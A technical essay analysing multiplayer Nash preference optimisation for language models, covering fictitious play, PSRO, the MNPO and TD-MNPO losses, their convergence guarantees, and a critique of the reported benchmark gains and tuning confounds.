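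The average may also keep moving if there are several equilibria. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) gives an example with two options that always tie. Under one rule for breaking ties, the second option's share keeps returning to both 1/2 and 2/3. The equivalent for a language model would be drifting between two wordings that the judge rates as equally good.

This guarantee, like others for the average iterate, requires the developer to keep every checkpoint. Munos and colleagues' algorithm Nash-EMA avoids this by playing against a single model whose parameters are a moving average of past parameters. That model only approximates the mixture of past policies, because averaging two networks' parameters doesn't average their output probabilities. Developers often use the last model even when the theory covers only the average. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly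 an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) acknowledges this mismatch for its own fine-tuning method, which trains a model to imitate example responses.

A KL penalty helps here too. *Stochastic fictitious play* replaces the best response with a softer choice proportional to $\exp(P(y \succ q)/\tau)$, which is the penalised best response when the anchor is uniform. Markakis and Santorinaios credit the convergence proof to Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002). Because the soft response changes continuously with the average $q$, it converges when $q$ does. The responses and their average then have the same limit, so the last policy reaches the same penalised equilibrium as the average.

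### Growing a pool and solving the game among its members

Fictitious play gives every past policy the same weight. *Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, choose the weights by solving a smaller game. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes the procedure, which for a symmetric game comes to this:

1. Play the members of the pool against one another and record the payoffs in a table.
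2. Solve the game in which each player may pick only members of the pool. The solution gives each member a weight.
3. Train a new policy to be a best response to the weighted pool.
4. Add the new policy to the pool and repeat.

In the cycle, a pool that starts with A first adds C. Between A and C, the solution is always to play C, so the next best response is B. With all three in the pool, the solution is the uniform mixture, which is the equilibrium. Weighting A and C equally would have failed at the second step, because the best response to that mixture is C, which is already in the pool. Fictitious play gets past this point only by counting C repeatedly until B becomes the better response.

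Researchers measure how good a pool is by its *population exploitability*, the most a rival can gain against the pool's best mixture of members. Against A alone, a rival can win 66.7% of the time, a gain of 16.7 percentage points over a tie. With A and C, the best mixture gives C two thirds of the weight and limits a rival to 55.6%. With all three, the gain is zero. A pool can therefore be valuable even if each of its members is easy to beat.

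PSRO can still be slow. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) constructs games where the gap stays at $2/k$ until at least iteration $2^{k-1}$ under double oracle, the older method that PSRO generalises. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that for every rule that weights the pool using only the payoffs among its members, there is a symmetric game in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or must first add every possible strategy. The weights don't depend on how the pool performs against strategies outside it, so PSRO may keep adding strategies that do little against them.

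The alternative, Global PSRO, trains several candidates at a time, each against a different weighting of the pool. It estimates what the population exploitability would be after adding each candidate, and picks the candidate with the lowest estimate. It also adds a best response to the improved pool.

### Diversity in game solving

Another remedy is to reward each new policy for differing from the existing ones. Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared Global PSRO with PSD-PSRO, which does this using KL divergence to measure the difference. Their experiments covered Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Liar's Dice and the card game Goofspiel with 5 and 13 cards. All methods had the same budget of game steps. The table gives the estimated population exploitability in 13-card Goofspiel, averaged over four runs, where lower is better. Each row shows a different rule for weighting the pool.

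| Weighting rule | Plain, 19.2m steps | Diverse, 19.2m steps | Plain, 153.6m steps | Diverse, 153.6m steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium of the pool | 0.579 | 0.670 | 0.193 | 0.211 |
| AlphaRank | 0.459 | 0.599 | 0.178 | 0.160 |
| Projected replicator dynamics | 0.667 | 0.739 | 0.366 | 0.309 |
| Equal weights | 0.500 | 0.554 | 0.230 | 0.149 |

The diversity reward made the pool worse early on under all four rules. By the end it had improved the pool under three of them, most clearly with equal weights, although some of the late differences are within the variation between runs. Global PSRO reached 0.305 at the earlier point and 0.046 at the later one, far below any of the diverse pools. The paper concludes that favouring diverse additions alone does not reliably improve a pool.

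Two further tests support this conclusion. When the experimenters kept Global PSRO's varied candidates but chose among them at random, performance fell sharply. When they added a diversity reward to the candidates' training, results improved most in Leduc poker, and gains elsewhere were smaller or inconsistent. Varied candidates therefore seem useful, provided that the method then selects those that fill a gap in the pool. In Kuhn poker, the smallest game, plain PSRO did as well as Global PSRO or slightly better.

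These games have exact rules, and millions of rounds take little compute. Each language model added to a pool would require a training run, and measuring the pool's exploitability would require training a strong rival as well. A pool of ten models also has 45 pairs whose win rates someone must estimate.

Work on language models has so far used only parts of this approach. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses PSRO with a language model as the oracle, but the model writes programs that play games such as repeated rock-paper-scissors. Showing the model a single dominant opponent could lead it to write a narrow strategy that was weak against the other opponents, while showing it the top five encouraged more robust strategies.

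In preference training, Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *Elo-Evolve*, train one model against three frozen outside models. They choose the opponent for each prompt by its Elo rating, the score used to rank chess players, and opponents rated closer to the model are more likely to be chosen. Hahn and colleagues match models by reputation score, at first with opponents whose scores are very different and later with opponents whose scores are close. Neither method weights opponents by solving the game among them, as PSRO does. Like a reward model's scores, ratings cannot represent a cycle. Three opponents that always answered A, B and C would end up with the same rating, though a model that always answers A needs practice mainly against C, which beats A.

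### Does training against different models still solve the game?

Cai and Zheng object that different opponents break the symmetry of the original game, and they are right about frozen outside models. The policy then has to be a best response to those models instead of to copies of itself. The multiplayer duality gap of Wu and colleagues doesn't distinguish these two conditions. Against the 50/30/20 pool, the gap is zero for a model that always answers C, so a gap of zero against frozen opponents is not evidence of an equilibrium.

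The objection is too broad if it is applied to different models in general. If all the models keep learning with the same judge, anchor and KL penalty, the only equilibrium is still the regularised NLHF policy, however different the models are at the start. Using past checkpoints as opponents is also compatible with the original game, as fictitious play shows, but without a penalty, fictitious play's guarantee covers only the average policy.

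The best reply to Cai and Zheng is that the right equilibrium is useless if training can't reach it. A model that always answers A in the cycle learns nothing from playing against itself, because every comparison is a tie. When Hahn and colleagues' method trains on preference pairs, it discards ties, and they point out that instructions all models answer equally well, or equally badly, provide no signal. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026), a self-play method that imitates human-written responses, faces a similar problem as the model's responses come to resemble the human ones. It therefore also keeps comparing the model's responses with those of the initial model.

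The opponent's strength also matters. Suppose two responses have Bradley-Terry scores of 1 and 0. Against an opponent with a score of 0.5, they win 62% and 38% of the time. Against one with a score of 4.5, they win 2.9% and 1.1% of the time, and it would take many more comparisons to tell which response is better. This is a reason to match a model with opponents of similar strength, but not to prefer outside models, because a copy of the model is always equally strong.

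Outside models can add different responses, but whether this helps depends on the training method. Zhao and colleagues reward only the model's own responses. If the model always answers A, an opponent that answers C will beat it more often, but since every sample is an A, the rewards cannot move the model towards B or C. In the preference-pair version of Hahn and colleagues' method, the winning response can come from another model, so a model can learn an answer it would never have produced. This advantage comes from imitating other models and does not depend on the game having more players.

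A fixed pool can do harm even when its opponents provide a useful training signal. When Zhao and colleagues matched opponents very narrowly, training came to rely on one of the three, and the model's win rate on a standard benchmark then fell from 50.8% to 43.6%. They attribute the fall to the opponent getting worse, but overfitting to that opponent seems more likely, because the opponent was frozen and its responses had been stored in advance.

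A developer could combine the two aims by first training against varied outside models, then gradually replacing them with copies of the current model. If the outside models' weight falls to zero, training can again settle only at a symmetric equilibrium. If they keep a fifth of the weight, the model may have to compensate for them indefinitely, as it did for the initial checkpoint that always answered A.

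## The MNPO training method and what it converges to

The standard version of MNPO fills its opponent pool with the model's own past checkpoints. In the training loss, however, these checkpoints act only as anchors, because the judge always compares two responses from the current policy. This follows from a step in the derivation where Wu and colleagues replace win rates with a constant. The choice of anchors, and whether any of them stays fixed, then determines where training can converge.

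### From the update to a loss

Suppose $n$ players share one judge. In each round, player $i$ moves to the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\left[P\big(\pi \succ \pi_j^{(t)}\big) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_j^{(t)}\big)\right]$$

The player gains from a high average win rate and pays for moving away from its rivals' policies. A larger $\eta$ means larger steps here, but smaller ones in INPO. The solution is the multiplicative-weights update that appeared in the comparison of the two scoring rules:

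$$\pi_i^{(t+1)}(y) \;\propto\; G_t(y)\,\exp\big(\eta\, q_t(y)\big)$$

Here $q_t(y)$ is the average win rate of response $y$ against the rivals, and $G_t(y)$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities the rivals give $y$. The geometric mean appears because, as Vojnović explains, averaging several KL penalties amounts to a single penalty for moving away from the geometric mean of the policies. A very low probability from even one rival therefore makes $G_t(y)$ small. If one rival gives a response probability 0.5 and another gives it 0.0001, the ordinary mean is 0.25 but the geometric mean is only 0.007.

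This example uses the earlier three-way cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three. A player faces two rivals with different policies, and $\eta$ is set to 10 to make the change easy to see.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rival's policy | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| The other rival's policy | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Geometric mean, rescaled to add up to 100% | 33.3% | 40.8% | 25.8% |
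| Average win rate against the rivals | 0.525 | 0.483 | 0.492 |
| Updated policy | 42.3% | 34.2% | 23.5% |

A gains because it has the highest average win rate, and the other two lose.

The last row requires dividing by a normalising constant, the sum over all possible responses. That is easy for three answers and impossible for a language model. The constant cancels, however, in the ratio of two responses' probabilities. Define

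$$h_t(\pi, y, y') = \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\log\frac{\pi_j^{(t)}(y)}{\pi_j^{(t)}(y')}$$

This measures how much more strongly $\pi$ favours $y$ over $y'$ than the rivals do on average. The updated policy satisfies

$$h_t\big(\pi^{(t+1)}, y, y'\big) = \eta\,\big[q_t(y) - q_t(y')\big]$$

for every pair of responses. For A and C in the table, the new policy's log-ratio is 0.59 and the rivals' average is 0.26. The difference, 0.33, is ten times the gap between the win rates. Wu and colleagues show that no other policy satisfies the equation for every pair, so a developer could train the model by minimising the squared difference between the two sides.

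That loss would still need an estimate of each response's win rate. Wu and colleagues avoid this as INPO does, with a loss that uses one verdict per pair:

$$L'_t(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(h_t(\pi, y_w, y_l) - c\big)^2\right]$$

The current policy generates two responses, and the judge picks the winner $y_w$ over the loser $y_l$. Because $c$ is a constant, the target gap between them is the same however clear the win. The size of a response's advantage depends on how often it wins. A response that wins 55% of its comparisons is pulled up by $c$ in 55% of them and down by $c$ in 45%, so the average pull is $0.1c$. In general, a response with win rate $p$ ends up at $c(2p-1)$ relative to the average response. This equals the shift in the update, $\eta(p - \tfrac12)$, if $c = \eta/2$.

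Wu and colleagues instead write $c = 1/(2\eta)$. This is INPO's constant, which is correct there because INPO's $\eta$ is the inverse of the learning rate. At the value they use, $\eta = 0.0075$, the target is 66.7 under the formula they print and 0.00375 under the one that matches their update, a difference of a factor of almost 18,000. They searched the same five values of $\eta$ as Zhang and colleagues did for INPO, which suggests that their code also follows INPO's convention. If so, the exact solution would multiply the odds between two responses by about 600,000 when their win rates differ by ten percentage points, which is close to a best response. Real training probably stops far short of that, since it takes a limited number of gradient steps at a small learning rate. The $\eta$ in the experiments is therefore a poor guide to how far the model moves in a round.

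### Which win rate the loss measures

Wu and colleagues state as Proposition 1 that the loss with the constant equals the loss with the win rates, up to a term that doesn't depend on $\pi$. The argument about average pulls shows that this is true when $y$'s win rate against the current policy $\pi_t$ equals its average win rate against all the rivals. Both responses come from $\pi_t$, so the share of comparisons that $y$ wins is its win rate against $\pi_t$, but the update calls for the average against all the rivals.

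The proof doesn't address this gap, because it uses the win rate against $\pi_t$ instead of the average win rate against the rivals and cites the INPO paper's algebra as applying "verbatim". In INPO, the current policy is the only opponent, so the two quantities are the same and the proof by Zhang and colleagues is correct. In MNPO, they are equal if every rival has the same policy as the current model. They are also equal, up to a constant that normalisation removes, if one response's lead over another is the same against every opponent, which is always true when there are only two responses. In the 60/40 example, the majority response leads by 0.1 against every opponent, so the example can't reveal the problem.

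In general, the policy that minimises the loss is

$$\pi^{(t+1)}(y) \;\propto\; G_t(y)\,\exp\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t)\big)$$

with $c = \eta/2$. The rivals still determine the geometric mean, but they have dropped out of the win rate.

In the cycle, suppose the 50/30/20 policy is the current model and the 20/50/30 policy is the previous checkpoint. C wins 53.3% of the time against the current model and 45.0% against the previous checkpoint.

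| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update with the average win rate | 42.3% | 34.2% | 23.5% |
| Minimiser of the loss | 39.3% | 24.7% | 36.0% |

The stated update gives C less than its share of the geometric mean, because C does badly against the older checkpoint. The loss gives C considerably more, because it counts only the current model's responses.

The developer could fix this simply by picking a policy from the pool at random for each of the two responses and sampling the response from that policy. A response's share of wins would then be its average win rate against the pool's members. The constant would again have the effect stated in Proposition 1, but the developer would have to generate text from several stored models.

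Practice departs from the assumption in other ways too. The proof needs two independent draws, but Zhang and colleagues generate eight responses per prompt and train on the best and the worst, which they select by a knockout tournament with eleven verdicts per prompt. Training on the best and the worst gives clearer contrasts, but the share of training pairs a response wins is no longer its win rate against the policy. In the first of MNPO's three rounds, the responses come from the dataset, so the proposition applies to that round only if the starting model could have produced them with the same probabilities.

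### Past checkpoints as anchors

The version that Wu and colleagues train with a single judge, TD-MNPO ("time-dependent" MNPO), replaces the rivals with recent checkpoints and gives each its own weight $\lambda_j$. With a squared distance, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \sum_{j=0}^{n-2}\lambda_j \log\frac{\pi_{t-j}(y_w)}{\pi_{t-j}(y_l)} - \eta\,\delta^\star\right)^2\right]$$

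where $\eta\,\delta^\star$ is the target gap, either a constant as before or a value based on reward scores. With $n = 3$, the sum contains the current policy and the one before it. Each round of their Algorithm 1 is ordinary self-play. The current policy $\pi_t$ generates both responses in every pair, and training fits $\pi_{t+1}$ to the judge's verdicts by minimising the loss. After $T$ rounds, the algorithm returns the last policy. At no point does an older checkpoint generate a response. Its only contribution is the probability it assigns to each of the two responses that the current policy wrote.

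The same policy can have opposite effects as an anchor and as an opponent. Suppose an old checkpoint in the cycle usually answers B. As an opponent, it makes A more attractive because A beats B, but as an anchor it makes B more likely, however the judge rates B. The original update contains both effects, while the TD-MNPO loss keeps only the anchor effect. Under TD-MNPO the model plays only against itself, so the benefits that a varied pool of opponents might have, such as exposing a weakness that the current model doesn't exploit, cannot explain the method's results.

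The paper's appendix also supports this reading. Wu and colleagues discuss using outside language models as the other players, and derive the same kind of loss from a different objective, in which a policy maximises reward with a separate KL penalty for diverging from each outside model. They call these models teachers and describe the method as an extension of knowledge distillation, in which one model learns to imitate others. That description fits the loss better than the language of competition does.

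The weights matter as well. Wu and colleagues don't require them to add up to one, and they searched over values from 0 to 0.9 for two points in the history. If the weights add up to $s < 1$, the remaining $1-s$ acts as a hidden anchor that gives every possible text the same probability. When training settles, the current and past policies coincide, and the solution is

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \exp\left(\frac{\eta}{1-s}\,P(y \succ \pi)\right)$$

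This is the regularised NLHF policy with a uniform anchor and a penalty of $\tau = (1-s)/\eta$. A uniform anchor is harmless for three colours, but it pulls a language model towards random strings of words, since nearly all possible texts are gibberish. If the weights add up to more than one, the policy becomes more concentrated in every round, even if all verdicts are ties.

Using reward scores for the target changes the method more fundamentally. Wu and colleagues borrow this option from reward-aware preference optimization, a method by Sun and colleagues that fits the model's log-ratios to differences in reward. If the target is $\eta\,[r(y) - r(y')]$, the minimiser multiplies the anchors by $\exp(\eta\, r(y))$, and no win rate remains. With the current policy as the only anchor, $t$ rounds of this give

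$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_1(y)\,\exp\big(t\,\eta\, r(y)\big)$$

where $\pi_1$ is the starting model. That is the RLHF solution with a penalty of $1/(t\eta)$, which becomes weaker every round. Vojnović derives the same formula for a whole network of models. Wu and colleagues say that the game structure still lets their method handle preferences that form cycles, but a policy trained only on reward differences cannot represent a cycle, however many checkpoints it uses as anchors.

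### What "number of players" counts

Wu and colleagues present several existing methods as special cases of TD-MNPO and give each a number of players. Some of them are shown here, with the source of the training responses added:

| Method | Policies in the log-ratio | Players | Source of the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | None | 1 | Stored data |
| DPO | Starting model | 2 | Stored data |
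| IPO | Starting model | 2 | Stored data |
| SPPO | Current policy | 2 | Current policy |
| INPO | Current policy and starting model | 3 | Current policy |

The number of players is the number of anchors plus one, regardless of how many policies generate responses or how many the model has to beat. DPO counts as a two-player method even though it learns from a fixed set of judged pairs and has no opponent. INPO counts as a three-player method, although the paper's abstract lists it among methods "restricted to two-player interactions".

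The fit is looser for some methods than for others. The squared loss has a finite target gap, but DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so the paper lists DPO's target as infinite. SPPO fits each response separately to an estimate of its win rate, without forming a log-ratio between two responses. For INPO, the paper's overview swaps the two weights and gives the target as $1/(2\tau)$, whereas Zhang and colleagues use $1/(2\eta)$ and set $\tau$ to a third of $\eta$. Implementing INPO from the overview would therefore give the starting model two thirds of the weight instead of one third, and make the target gap three times too large.

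INPO is also similar to three-player TD-MNPO. Both run for three rounds in the published experiments. In the first round, both use the starting model as the only anchor. In the second, both use the current policy and the starting model. They differ only in the third round, where INPO keeps the starting model and TD-MNPO replaces it with the policy from the second round. With the same weights, target and data, the two methods would produce identical models in the first two rounds.

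### Fixed and moving anchors

As Vojnović points out, MNPO's objective and its update also differ in this way. The objective penalises each policy for diverging from the reference policy, which never changes, while the update penalises it for diverging from its rivals' latest policies, which change every round. The update therefore lets a model drift any distance from where it began, as long as each step is small.

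In the 60/40 example, the update raises the log-odds of the majority response A against B by $0.1\eta$ in every round, without limit. From an even split with $\eta = 1$, A's share is 57% after three rounds and 99.3% after fifty. With a fixed even anchor and $\tau = 0.1$, it would stop at 73%. So the update approaches the maximal lottery of the game without a penalty, which is not the solution of the stated objective. B's probability shrinks towards zero, although Wu and colleagues note that their update keeps every probability positive and describe this as "preventing premature collapse". A fixed anchor does prevent this shrinkage to zero, because it keeps each response's probability at or above the anchor's probability times $e^{-1/\tau}$, as Vojnović shows.

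With a moving anchor, every policy that always gives the same response is a fixed point, however bad the response. If all players always answer A, the geometric mean gives A all the probability, and reweighting cannot raise another answer's probability above zero. A language model never reaches such a policy exactly, so the behavior near these fixed points matters more. Vojnović proves that a single-response policy attracts the players if its response beats every other response head to head, and repels them if some response beats it. In the 60/40 example, "always A" therefore attracts the players and "always B" repels them, while in the cycle all three single-response policies repel them.

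One might then expect the players in the cycle to settle on the equilibrium, which gives each answer a third of the time. They don't, because that policy repels them too. Suppose all players share the policy $\pi_t$, and let $\pi^*$ be the uniform equilibrium, which wins exactly half the time against every policy. Substituting the update into the KL divergence gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_{t+1}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_t) = \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_t}\left[e^{\eta\,(P(y \succ \pi_t) - 1/2)}\right]$$

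A policy wins half the time against itself, so the exponent averages zero. Because $e^x \ge 1 + x$, the expectation is at least one and its logarithm is at least zero. The divergence from the equilibrium therefore cannot fall, and it stays the same only if every response ties with the current policy. Vojnović proves more generally that when players have the same judge and the same $\eta$, any shared policy that gives every response some probability is unstable, unless the judge rates every pair as a tie.

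Smaller steps slow the drift without stopping it. Past checkpoints used as anchors also slow it. For small departures from the equilibrium of the cycle, a linear approximation of each update with $\eta = 1$ gives these rates:

| Anchors | Opponents | Change in distance per round |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | Current policy | +0.46% |
| Current and previous policy, equal weights | Current and previous policy | +0.27% |
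| Current and previous policy, equal weights | Current policy | +0.07% |
| Current policy (2/3) and a fixed uniform policy (1/3) | Current policy | −33% |

The second row is the update as Wu and colleagues state it, with two checkpoints as opponents, and the third is the update that the TD-MNPO loss produces. This supports their claim that a blend of past policies makes training smoother. At these rates, a small departure takes about 1,000 rounds to double with TD-MNPO's loss and about 150 with the current policy alone. Smaller steps alone don't explain the difference. Cutting $\eta$ by a third slows the circling as much as the extra anchor does, but the distance still grows by 0.2% a round. The mistake in Proposition 1 helps here, since an old checkpoint stabilises training more as a pure anchor than as both an anchor and an opponent.

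Only the update in the last row, which is INPO's, converges, because part of its anchor is fixed. The policy's distance from the equilibrium shrinks by a third each round. This rate makes INPO look slightly better than it is, since the uniform anchor is also the equilibrium of the cycle. Munos and colleagues' Nash-MD also blends the reference policy into the current one in each round, and Horwitz and colleagues list it among the methods whose final policy converges, at a rate of $1/T$.

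A pool of checkpoints could have the same effect if one of them stayed in it permanently. Vojnović shows that when some players are frozen and every other player is influenced by them, directly or through others, there is a fixed point that gives every response some probability. If the frozen players have a fifth of the weight, training reaches that point from any start when $\eta < 0.5$. TD-MNPO instead keeps only recent checkpoints in its pool, so each one eventually drops out. With three players, the starting model is gone by the third round.

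### The guarantee for the average policy

Wu and colleagues claim a guarantee only for the average of the policies over $T$ rounds, which they say approaches a Nash equilibrium at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$. They rely on standard results for multiplicative weights, but these assume that each player stays close to its own previous policy. The MNPO update instead keeps each player close to the geometric mean of its rivals' policies, which excludes its own. With two players, each one therefore updates from the other's previous policy. If they start from different policies, they swap places every round, and taking the geometric mean does nothing to bring them together.

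If all players start from the same model, they remain identical and the standard result applies. Otherwise, Vojnović adds a term for the disagreement between players, which vanishes over time if there are at least three players and $\eta$ is small enough. Under his bound, each round multiplies the disagreement by at most $(1 + \eta/2)/(n-1)$. With $\eta = 1$, this factor is 0.75 for three players and 0.15 for eleven. Faster agreement is an advantage of having more players, but it requires training several models, and TD-MNPO trains only one.

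For identical players, the result by Vojnović limits any rival's win rate against the average policy to

$$\frac12 + \frac{M_0}{\eta T} + \frac{\eta}{8}$$

where $M_0$ is the logarithm of one over the smallest probability that the starting model gives to any response. If the model starts with equal probabilities for $|\mathcal{Y}|$ responses, $M_0 = \log|\mathcal{Y}|$. The middle term shrinks as training gets longer. The last term is the price of taking finite steps, and it doesn't shrink unless $\eta$ does. The best choice is $\eta = \sqrt{8M_0/T}$, which makes the excess over one half equal to

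$$\sqrt{\frac{M_0}{2T}}$$

For ten equally likely responses and the three rounds that Wu and colleagues ran, the bound on the excess over one half is about 0.62. This is uninformative, because no win rate can exceed one half by more than 0.5. The bound becomes informative at five rounds and falls to 0.05 after 461. It is much weaker for real text. If the least likely response has 100 words and the model gives each word a probability of one half, the bound is uninformative before round 139 and needs almost 14,000 rounds to reach 0.05.

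The same proof gives a better bound against a rival close to the starting model, where the rival's KL divergence from that model replaces $M_0$. After three rounds, this version is informative only for rivals with a divergence below 1.5, which a tuned chat model can easily exceed. The bounds are worst cases, and the average may do much better in practice. In one of the simulations by Vojnović, where the players also have different judges, the average comes within 0.002 of the maximal lottery after 200,000 rounds, far closer than the theorem guarantees. But over the last 2,000 of those rounds, the probability of each response in the players' combined policy still swings between almost 0 and almost 1.

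Also, the guarantee covers an average of policies, while Algorithm 1 returns the final policy. In Vojnović's version, the average is over the policies at the start of each round, so for a run of three rounds, a third of it is the untrained starting model and the final model isn't included.

Wu and colleagues say that MNPO inherits the convergence properties of two-player methods. This is true of the result for the average policy, which Zhang and colleagues also prove for INPO at the same rate. Their result for the final policy does not carry over, because its proof relies on the fixed reference policy that the MNPO update omits. This loss is only theoretical for a run of three rounds, because INPO's upper bound on the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the final policy is at least $32/(\tau^2(T+1))$, which is 800 for $\tau = 0.1$ and $T = 3$. Bringing this value below 1 would take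 about 3,200 rounds.

INPO's theorem also requires the steps to become smaller as training goes on. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found by trial and error that gradually raising a setting called $\beta$ kept the model from getting worse in later rounds. They don't show where $\beta$ enters the TD-MNPO loss. If it multiplies the log-ratios, as it does in DPO, raising it makes each step smaller.

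## What the experiments show about opponents

In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, TD-MNPO scored higher on three chat benchmarks than DPO, SimPO, SPPO and INPO. Its lead over INPO, the best of those four, was about one point on AlpacaEval 2 and four on Arena-Hard. Tuning and chance could explain much of that lead, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of players.

### The main comparison

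The starting model was Gemma-2-9B-it, a nine-billion-parameter chat model from Google. Training ran for three rounds on a dataset of about 60,000 prompts. The first round used the dataset's stored responses, and in the other two the current model wrote new ones. The judge was a reward model, ArmoRM, and the *grader*, which scored the finished models, was a different language model, GPT-5-mini.

For 805 prompts, AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers with fixed reference answers and corrects the win rate for length. Arena-Hard also uses fixed reference answers, with 500 prompts. MT-Bench scores 80 two-turn conversations out of ten.

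| Method | Players, as the MNPO paper counts them | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 50.15 | 44.97 | 6.49 |
| DPO | 2 | 54.35 | 45.63 | 6.87 |
| SimPO | 1 | 55.16 | 45.04 | 6.87 |
| SPPO | 2 | 55.97 | 43.89 | 6.86 |
| INPO | 3 | 56.09 | 48.03 | 6.95 |
| TD-MNPO | 3 | 57.27 | 52.26 | 7.03 |

INPO and TD-MNPO both have three players by this count, so an extra player can't explain the difference between them. They differ in their third-round anchors and in how the experimenters chose the settings. The comparison with DPO and SimPO has another problem, because those methods learn from stored responses while TD-MNPO also learns from new ones.

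Some of the absolute scores are hard to believe. TD-MNPO scores 52.26 on Arena-Hard, while GPT-5 scores 41.42. A nine-billion-parameter model is very unlikely to answer difficult prompts better than GPT-5, so the grading probably rewards style or format to some extent. Llama-3.1-8B scores 5.24 on AlpacaEval 2, although Wu and colleagues report 24.80 for the older Llama-3-8B in another experiment. Comparisons between versions of Gemma are safer, but one training method may still have fitted the model more closely to the grader's preferences than another.

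The academic benchmarks add little. TD-MNPO has the highest average on seven tests of instruction following, knowledge and common sense, at 71.08 against 70.25 for INPO. Nearly all of this lead comes from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the difference is 11 questions out of 198. Without GPQA, the averages are 77.4 for TD-MNPO, 77.3 for INPO and 77.6 for DPO. On mathematics and coding, TD-MNPO averages 48.10, and the next best method, SPPO, averages 47.33. TD-MNPO is the only method to score above zero on the AIME 2024 competition, where it solved one problem out of 30 (3.33%). If TD-MNPO had missed that problem, SPPO would be slightly ahead on average.

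### How much could be noise?

Wu and colleagues repeated the AlpacaEval 2 comparison with three graders and give means and standard deviations over three runs:

| Grader | Starting model | DPO | INPO | TD-MNPO | Lead over INPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 47.83 ± 0.92 | 48.32 ± 1.26 | 49.30 ± 0.95 | 54.05 ± 1.58 | 4.75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.95 ± 0.13 | 43.87 ± 0.45 | 47.78 ± 0.14 | 49.21 ± 0.14 | 1.43 |
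| GPT-5-mini | 49.95 ± 0.18 | 53.98 ± 0.34 | 56.16 ± 0.06 | 57.20 ± 0.09 | 1.04 |

All three graders rank the methods in the same order, but the size of the differences depends on the grader. The step from INPO to TD-MNPO accounts for 76% of TD-MNPO's total improvement over the starting model under GPT-4 Turbo and 14% under GPT-5-mini.

The small standard deviations probably come from grading the same models more than once, because the starting model's scores vary about as much as those of the trained models, and it had no further training. Repeating the training would show whether the method reliably produces a better model, but it usually adds much more variation.

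*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* reports an independent experiment that trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct three times with each of nine configurations, including four versions of INPO. The standard deviation between training runs ranged from 0.4 to 3.1 points on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o-mini as grader, and from 1.9 to 5.4 points on Arena-Hard. It was typically a little over two points on each benchmark.

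If Gemma's scores have a standard deviation of two points from run to run, two runs of the same method would differ by at least 1.18 points about two times in three. TD-MNPO's lead of 4.23 points on Arena-Hard is more impressive. With a standard deviation of 2.2, two equally good methods would differ by at least that much about one time in six.

On Llama-3-8B, Wu and colleagues report AlpacaEval 2 scores of 41.48 for INPO and 42.94 for TD-MNPO. TD-MNPO was therefore ahead on both base models, by 1.5 points on this one and 1.2 on the other. TD-MNPO as tuned seems more likely than not to do slightly better than INPO as tuned, though the cause of any advantage is a separate question. The Arena-Hard result is worth replicating.

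### More players or more tuning?

Wu and colleagues also varied the number of players in TD-MNPO, which is the number of anchors plus one:

| Players | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 53.32 | 54.34 | 57.27 | 57.42 |

The paper concludes that adding players consistently helps, with diminishing returns after three. Most of the gain, 2.93 points, comes from increasing the number of players from two to three.

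The one- and two-player versions of TD-MNPO score lower than other methods with the same number of players. SimPO, counted as a one-player method, scores 55.16, and SPPO, which has two players and uses the current policy as its anchor, scores 55.97. The gain from a third player is 1.3 points when measured against SPPO, compared with 2.9 against two-player TD-MNPO. The smaller versions of TD-MNPO may simply have had poor settings.

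The experiment barely tests the effect of adding a fourth player. Three rounds of training produce few checkpoints, so three different anchors are available only in the last round. In that round, the four-player version keeps the starting model as an anchor, while the three-player version drops it. The rest of training can be identical. The extra 0.15 points therefore reflect one change in one round and don't show what effect a long history of opponents would have.

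Tuning is a more serious confound. Wu and colleagues tried six weights for each of two anchors in the history, so one anchor allows six settings and two allow 36, while a version without anchors has no weights to tune. Picking the best of many noisy results raises the reported score even if all the settings are equally good. If scores have a standard deviation of two points between training runs, the best of six would be about 2.5 points above average and the best of 36 about 4.2 points above. The reported gains over one player are 1.0 points with one anchor and 3.95 with two.

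That calculation is close to a worst case because it assumes that the experimenters tried every combination and chose the winner by its AlpacaEval 2 score. Their description of the search doesn't make clear whether they did either. If they chose the winner on separate data, the effect would be smaller. But the ablation results are consistent with most of the gain coming from the search.

The competing methods also had less tuning. Wu and colleagues ran INPO with the settings from its original paper, which used another base model. INPO is sensitive to its settings. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, multiplying the step size by eight and cutting the KL penalty to a quarter lowered INPO's AlpacaEval 2 score from 53.69 to 30.24, below the 34.83 of the model before training. Doubling the step size with the same penalty lowered the score by 1.6 points, which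 is more than TD-MNPO's lead.

### No cycles to solve

ArmoRM gives each response to a prompt a single score and the higher score wins, so preferences in these experiments can't form cycles, which are the main argument for using a game. Without a KL penalty, the game therefore has the same solution as RLHF, which is to give the response with the highest score.

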